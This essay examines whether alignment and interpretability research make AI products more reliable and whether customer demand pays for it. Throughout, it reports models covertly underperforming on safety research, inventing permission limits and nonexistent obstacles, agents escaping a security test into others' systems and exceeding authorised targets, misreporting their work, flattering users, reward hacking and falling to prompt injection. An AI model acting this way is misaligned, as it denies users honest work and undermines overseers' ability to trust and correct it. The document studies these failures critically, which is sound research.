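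Alignment research should help when a model can do a task but does something else. It should help much less when the model lacks the ability, or when rounding errors and random word choices decide the outcome. Some product failures are of the first kind. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, from OpenAI, reports that the most common deception in deployed models is simple, such as pretending to have finished a task. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit its limits and to ask for clarification when a task was impossible or unclear, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

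Evaluation awareness, one of Christiano's special problems, has also become an ordinary problem since 2022, which gives companies a practical reason to care about it if they want to know how reliable their products are.

### Training on people's preferences

The best example of alignment research improving a product is InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022. Its predecessor, GPT-3, had learned only to continue text, so it might follow a question with more questions. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for the model to imitate and then ranked several of its answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score $r$ that predicted these rankings:

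$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks that called for using only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information about 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. A model a hundred times smaller can't have contained more knowledge, so much of GPT-3's problem was that its output wasn't directed at answering the question.

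The same kind of training can make other parts of reliability worse. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration on a subset of MMLU before and after this training. The calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.074, so in the version that customers received, the model's confidence was a less accurate guide to whether its answers were right.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, then began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI later blamed a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update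 anyway.

The training for both InstructGPT and the failed update rewarded the model for responses people approved of. This works as long as approval is a good guide to quality. Flattery is a reliability problem as well as an alignment problem, because a flattering model's answer depends on what the person asking wants to hear. If a tenant and a landlord each ask whether a clause in their lease is valid, and each mentions the answer they want, they may get opposite answers.

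### Bad habits that spread

Training a model to misbehave in one area can also make it misbehave in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as saying that AI should enslave people, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

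In a control experiment, the training examples contained equally insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the harmful answers didn't appear. The model had therefore generalized from something about the apparent intention behind the code. A developer who fine-tunes a model on carelessly chosen data could make it unreliable in areas that nobody thought to retest. Persona vectors are one way to screen the data first. The damage is also erratic. If the model answered every one of those questions badly 20% of the time, most users would see nothing wrong, but its outcome consistency would be only 0.36.

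Researchers at OpenAI later used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature that largely controlled the effect, and found that fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples mostly reversed it. This is one of the better examples of alignment research carrying over to products, because an experiment on misalignment revealed a fault that any company could cause by accident when fine-tuning a model.

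Cheating can similarly lead to other misbehaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks in training also became more likely to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the wider, more dangerous misbehaviour mostly failed to develop, but the everyday problem of cheating remained.

### GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research

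In August 2026, OpenAI's own researchers told the company that GPT-6 Astra was hard to use for safety research. The model abandoned working solutions, added unnecessary preliminary steps and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had created. One project, on evaluating sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days and then advanced quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

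IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the investigation that OpenAI published on 4 November, describes how the company tested the suspicion. OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. It then used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work Astra completed. Astra finished about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

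OpenAI then removed successive groups of attempts to see which ones produced the difference:

| Attempts included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Excluding open refusals | 5 |
| Also excluding written decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also excluding any ethical doubt in the written reasoning | 0.75 |

Open refusals and stated decisions to do less account for only about a fifth of the gap. About two-thirds of the gap disappears after excluding attempts in which Astra expressed some ethical doubt, however briefly, but never wrote down a decision to do less. This correlation doesn't prove that the doubts caused the poor work, because excluding attempts after the fact may also exclude particular kinds of task.

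The problem also occurred in employees' daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. It contained ethical doubt in 7.9% of safety and alignment requests and 2.9% of capabilities requests. The figures for withholding help are probably too low, since most of the underperformance in the experiment occurred without a stated decision. In one case, Astra noticed that repairing some code would help an experiment in training models to evade monitors, and it withheld the repair without telling the researcher.

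Most commentators didn't think Astra was plotting against safety research. In the reactions collected in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research suggested that such tasks resemble those a model has learned to refuse, but aren't clear enough cases for it to refuse openly. Neel Nanda replied to a similar defence that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Both points seem right, since the motive may have been harmless but the concealment was not. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy in Astra's reasoning, though it couldn't rule out motives the model never wrote down.

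The cause is still uncertain. IT之家 reports that the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning. One automatic grader scored covert underperformance above both open refusal and complete work, but OpenAI couldn't show that the grader caused the gap. One fine-tuning dataset made models more likely to invent restrictions on their permissions and stop work in the name of safety. When the researchers subtracted from Astra the change in weights that this dataset produces, the gap disappeared and safety work improved. Other experiments did not show that the dataset alone explained Astra's behaviour, so editing the weights removed the gap and gave a useful clue about its cause, but did not establish the cause.

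### How a model's values can make its work uneven

By Princeton's measure, Astra's robustness to the change in description was about 10/16, or 0.63, even though the technical content of the tasks stayed the same. A tester who used only one of the two descriptions would have missed this difference and concluded only that the model was better or worse at coding.

Values can also make results vary between runs of the same task. Suppose a model has doubts about a task in half of its runs, and succeeds 30% of the time when it has them and 90% of the time when it doesn't. Its overall success rate is 60%, and its outcome consistency on that task is 0.04, compared with 0.64 if it never had doubts. Someone who saw only the results would think the model was erratic, even if it reacted to doubt the same way every time.

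Asking such a model to be careful can widen the performance gap, which grew by 50% when OpenAI added an instruction to that effect. Astra seems to have responded by becoming more cautious about whether to help, whereas a customer who writes "be careful" presumably wants fewer mistakes.

Open refusal would be much easier to deal with than covert underperformance. If a model always declined a certain kind of work and explained why, a company could give that work to a person or another model. When a model covertly underperforms, the company doesn't know to reassign the work, and researchers may wrongly conclude that a method doesn't work when the model never properly tried it. Reliability therefore depends more on whether a model acts on its scruples predictably and tells the user than on whether it has any.

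### Caution and persistence

Astra clearly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in another of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation based on a July 2026 incident in which the company's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When given a difficult or impossible task without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

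By contrast, a test by the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on the software that other programs depend on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two results can both be true because they come from different tasks, and neither measures how well Astra respects limits in general.

OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, shows why it is hard to correct one tendency without disturbing another. It was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without giving up, but it also carried on without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave less accurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI cancelled the release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the right balance between persistence and staying within limits remains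 difficult to find, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a system card that thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to the card, the model is about level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Whatever alignment researchers call this behavior, customers would probably find the product unreliable because of it.

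### How often models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing its own comparisons of models in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives these rates for 25 scenarios:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
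| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce this failure. The top seven models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both do a lot of alignment research. This is only weak evidence that the research explains their ranking, because their models also differ from the others in size, training data and general ability.

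Even the low rates matter for an agent that works all day. In a report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan points out that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent met 20 a day and each were independent, it would cheat at least once on 57% of days at a rate of 4.1%, and on 15% of days at a rate of 0.8%.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create the benchmark, said that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help, so a company should try those before anything more elaborate.

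Honesty about tasks also does not guarantee resistance to manipulation. Gray Swan measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best on this test, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. The model that best resisted prompt injection was not the most honest about tasks, so a company choosing an agent has to check both.

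### Aligned agents in a team

Companies increasingly use several agents together, and an agent that behaves well alone may not behave as well in a team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

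No program could meet the goals for both cost and sepsis treatment. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500, so even a program that treated only 27 patients, all with sepsis, and discharged the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had information that a missed case was fatal, and they had to choose which goal to give up.

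Teams of one manager and eight programmers caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than single agents did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, 36 points with Opus 4.7, and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. An operator therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from the single agent's, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

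Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Each programmer worked on one part, so teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the missed patients or try to fix the fault. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but the difference fell to 4 points after the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. Another language model judged from the transcripts which behaviours had occurred. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

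Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to appoint one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. These are ordinary management practices that required no access to the models' internals. The study covered only Claude models, so other model families might need a different remedy.

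### Consistently misaligned, or well-meaning and erratic

An AI agent can behave consistently without being aligned. For example, an airline's refund agent might learn that saving money earns a reward and reject every claim above $200, whatever the rules say. An aligned agent can also be erratic, as when it tries to pay customers what they are owed but misreads the dates on one claim in ten.

The first agent would need retraining, but if the second agent's mistakes are independent, running it three times on each claim and taking the majority decision would cut its error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

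Hägele and colleagues liken failures that are mostly bias to misalignment, and failures that are mostly variance to industrial accidents. They expect accidents to make up a larger share of failures as AI takes on harder work, because errors become more random in longer tasks. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the study switches between its technical measure of incoherence and the everyday meaning of the word.

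An agent that deliberately sabotages one run in ten and succeeds in the rest has an error of 0.1, a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, so 90% of its error counts as incoherent. An honest agent that fails by accident in one run in ten gets the same figures, because the measure depends only on how failures are distributed across runs.

A model's apparent values can vary from run to run. When the same researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time. A single reassuring answer is therefore poor evidence of what the model will do next time.

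Astra's failures could also have been mistaken for chance, since it completed only a small part of the work under either description. OpenAI found the pattern by keeping the code the same and changing the work's apparent purpose. A company can test its own agent the same way, for example by giving it refund claims that differ only in whether the customer is polite, angry or a journalist.

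## Whether demand for reliable products pays for interpretability research

One economic argument is that customers will pay for research that could make AI both safer and more dependable. Developers can't explain their models or say how badly they might go wrong, so buyers keep AI away from work where a few errors would do serious damage. A developer that could explain its models and limit their errors would win that business, and the revenue would fund more research.

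### Amodei's case

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known version of the argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He writes that many high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications don't use AI because developers can't fully limit what it does, and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He argues that better interpretability could help limit the possible errors. He adds that opacity is a legal barrier in some cases, such as mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. He said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, especially in industries that value explanations, and told competitors who disliked that to invest in interpretability too.

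Suppose an AI system saves a lender $50 per application, and each serious error costs $20,000. The lender gains if fewer than 0.25% of applications have such an error. If the true rate is 0.1%, but the lender knows only that it is below 1%, a cautious lender won't buy the system. Evidence that the rate is below 0.25% could therefore lead to a sale, even if the system is no more accurate than before.

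In this case, ordinary testing can provide the evidence. Four errors in 4,000 realistic test applications would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.23% on the error rate. But if the system controlled machinery and an error cost $50 million, the same saving would justify using it only if errors affected fewer than one task in a million, and confirming that would take millions of tests. Interpretability would be worth most to buyers who need error rates this low, but proofs based on a model's internals have so far covered only tiny networks, so no developer can yet sell them that assurance.

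A legal duty to explain decisions creates a more immediate demand for interpretability research. When a lender uses a language model to reject an applicant, the model's fluent explanation wouldn't be enough if it didn't describe how the model reached the decision. But the lender could instead use a readable scoring formula, and Rudin's argument that such formulas can be as accurate as opaque models is strongest for data like loan applications.

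### Adoption since the 2021 warning

In its 2021 final report, the National Security Commission on AI, a bipartisan body that advised the US government, warned that people would refuse to adopt, use or fund AI systems if the systems routinely failed to work as designed or were unpredictable in ways that could do serious harm. The Federation of American Scientists quotes this warning in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*.

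Adoption has since grown quickly. More than a million companies were using OpenAI's products by March 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's biggest problem may not be building AI*. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly 14 times as much as a year earlier, as Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*. Nobody could fully explain either company's models. The Decoder describes OpenAI's main difficulty as fitting AI into companies' existing work, which takes people who can adapt processes, data and software. It doesn't mention opacity among the obstacles.

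The commission's warning was conditional, so this growth doesn't prove it wrong. Models may have become reliable enough for many jobs without anyone understanding them, and companies may have started with jobs where people can easily catch mistakes. In programming, for example, tests and reviewers find many errors before they reach a customer.

Amodei's narrower claim could still be true, because company-wide totals don't show the amount of AI that banks or operators of dangerous machinery have declined to use. Anthropic's figures also stop in June, before it disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Still, the evidence suggests that opacity affects which jobs companies give to AI much more than whether they buy it, so interpretability could open up only part of the AI market.

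### Alignment taxes and windfalls

An alignment tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to make a system safer, while an alignment windfall is a safety method that pays for itself. Whether a method imposes a tax or brings a windfall depends partly on how far ahead the developer looks, and a company might consider only its profits over the next 3 to 12 months. Training on people's preferences was a windfall for OpenAI, because people preferred the resulting model to one a hundred times larger.

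Interpretability can save a developer money or add to its expenses. Probes on live traffic can save a lot for a developer that would monitor its models anyway. The savings that Kramár and colleagues found from combining a probe with a language model would reduce a $1 million monitoring bill to about $20,000. For a developer that would otherwise have no monitor, the same probe is a small burden, because it adds some expense and raises some false alarms.

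Models designed to be readable are usually much less efficient than ordinary ones. OpenAI's transformers with few connections, for example, require so much extra computing that a customer would have to value readability very highly to pay for it.

Whether customer demand pays for an audit before release depends on what the audit finds. Anthropic's auditors traced unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data, a fault that customers would have noticed. Finding out whether a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test also takes skilled staff and could delay a release, but most customers would see no difference in the product. A company that looked only one year ahead would count such an audit as a loss even if it prevented a disaster three years later.

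### Faults that buyers can't see

Customers can reward developers only for reliability they can observe. Suppose a buyer tries two agents on 1,000 tasks each. One has a hidden fault that causes serious harm once in every 100,000 tasks, while the other's developer spent heavily to find and remove the same fault. The faulty agent would cause serious harm about ten times over a million tasks, but it has a 99% chance of completing the trial without causing any, so the buyer has no reason to pay more for the other agent.

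Commercial pressure can favour a worse product. When OpenAI tested an update that made GPT-4o flatter people, users seemed to like it. A developer guided only by sales would also have more reason to fix visible mistakes than to look for a tendency that a model conceals. Some alignment researchers therefore doubt that demand for reliable products will fund work on the problems that worry them most.

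Others reply that companies face pressure from more than their customers. Courts, regulators and journalists can make a hidden fault expensive, and a government could stop a company from releasing a model it can't show to be safe. This pressure could work, but only if someone outside the company can detect the fault or the company expects that someone will.

Black-box methods may also satisfy customers before interpretability does. A company that wants an agent to give the same answer to reworded questions doesn't care whether the developer studied activations or trained on paraphrases. In the AxBench comparison, prompting beat all the steering methods tested. Interpretability would then have to bring in revenue by solving the remaining problems, such as the racial bias in hiring decisions that instructions failed to remove. Solving them could be valuable, but a developer would probably try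 the simpler methods first.

### How much of the research people use

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, examine why interpretability research has had so little practical effect. They call work actionable if its findings about a model lead someone to act differently for a purpose outside interpretability. Removing harmful training data because of what a method revealed or sending doubtful answers to a person would count. Giving other interpretability researchers a better explanation would not count by itself.

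They assess work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps. A paper that only suggests its findings could inform safety research does badly on both. Their example of work that does well on both is Anthropic's use of activations in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also want researchers to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning as well as with each other, and to check that an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact.

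A 2024 citation study by Mosbach and colleagues found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, and that most citations don't credit the papers with changing how anyone trains, designs or evaluates models. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who criticised them as insufficiently actionable. This figure is harder to interpret because it depends on what reviewers chose to mention, and most papers didn't receive this criticism even though the workshop was about actionability.

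Citations probably understate practical use, since companies don't publish everything they do. Google's probes and the detector Goodfire built for Rakuten are both used in products. Research can also have an effect years later. Orgad and colleagues say that research on induction heads, the parts of a transformer that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text, influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. But they describe the successful cases as a small fraction of the literature.

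They blame several things for this. Conferences accept new methods that nobody has applied, and reviewers may dismiss applications as mere engineering. Many studies use small models and examine only one predicted word at a time. The tools take expertise to use, and most need access to a model's weights and activations, which the leading developers keep private. This lack of access also limits who can buy interpretability. A bank that rents a closed model can't examine its internals, even if it is willing to pay, so the developer has to do the work or give someone else access.

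Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory research is worthwhile, but concede that for many lines of research, nobody has decisive evidence that interpretability outperforms the alternatives with little extra effort. An engineer choosing between methods would want that evidence.

### Who has paid so far

Much of the money for interpretability has come from funders who didn't expect a direct profit. Orgad and colleagues' work had support from the US National Science Foundation, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and a charitable foundation's gift to Harvard, among others. Inside AI companies, leaders may fund interpretability because they worry about future models, want to attract researchers or hope to reassure regulators. The field also suits researchers because it offers well-defined projects with quick results.

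The Federation of American Scientists' memorandum proposes still more public money, including grants, tax credits and government commitments to buy. It counts interpretability among the research that industry is unlikely to fund because the returns may not come soon. It also recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems by counting a lack of understanding against a bid. This would directly create a paying customer, but agencies would need a way to rank systems by interpretability, which the memorandum acknowledges is currently difficult.

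Private investors have become more interested since 2025. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, according to SV Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to the text of SV Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026), though the headline gives a lower amount. Anthropic contributed only $1 million to the first round. Amodei's stated reason for investing was that interpretability is among the best bets for making models understandable and steerable, which he called a foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly.

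These investments don't all depend on demand for reliability. Goodfire also uses interpretability for scientific discovery. It examined a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. An investor could expect a good return from work like this even if customers never paid for more predictable AI products.

### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

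In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. That summer, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times.

IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购* gives more details from The Information's reporting. A senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or making some other commercial arrangement. The companies didn't agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run.

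The talks show that OpenAI, a leading developer that already had its own interpretability researchers, thought more of this expertise might be worth billions. They also support part of the economic argument, because OpenAI sought help when it needed to know why its AI had failed. Goodfire's decision suggests that it expects other developers to pay for the same help.

But the price was only suggested, and it could have covered more than a product that makes AI reliable, such as a team of scarce specialists. Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Part of the price may therefore have been a bet on Cammarata's disputed claim that neurons are mostly legible. The talks also don't show that Goodfire's tools would have explained the breaches. When Anthropic investigated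 similar incidents, it learned much more from experiments on its models' behaviour than from examining their internals.

The talks also don't show how much customers will pay. Goodfire sells an AI research agent called Silico for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. Ten thousand subscriptions would bring in $120 million a year, so $5 billion would be about 42 years of that revenue. A buyer at that price would have to expect much larger sales, or savings and protection from incidents within its own business. It would be clearer evidence of commercial value if customers paid more for a model because its developer could explain it.

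On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors. Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, monitoring training runs and investigating unexpected behaviour. Political pressure was part of the reason, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and OpenAI connected the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The arrangement is therefore weak evidence of customer demand.

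OpenAI's arrangement with Goodfire also gives customers little help in comparing products. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, although it plans to publish some of its findings. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' access is very narrow, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. If Goodfire finds a hidden fault during training, OpenAI can fix it before release, but a customer choosing between OpenAI and a competitor may never learn about it.
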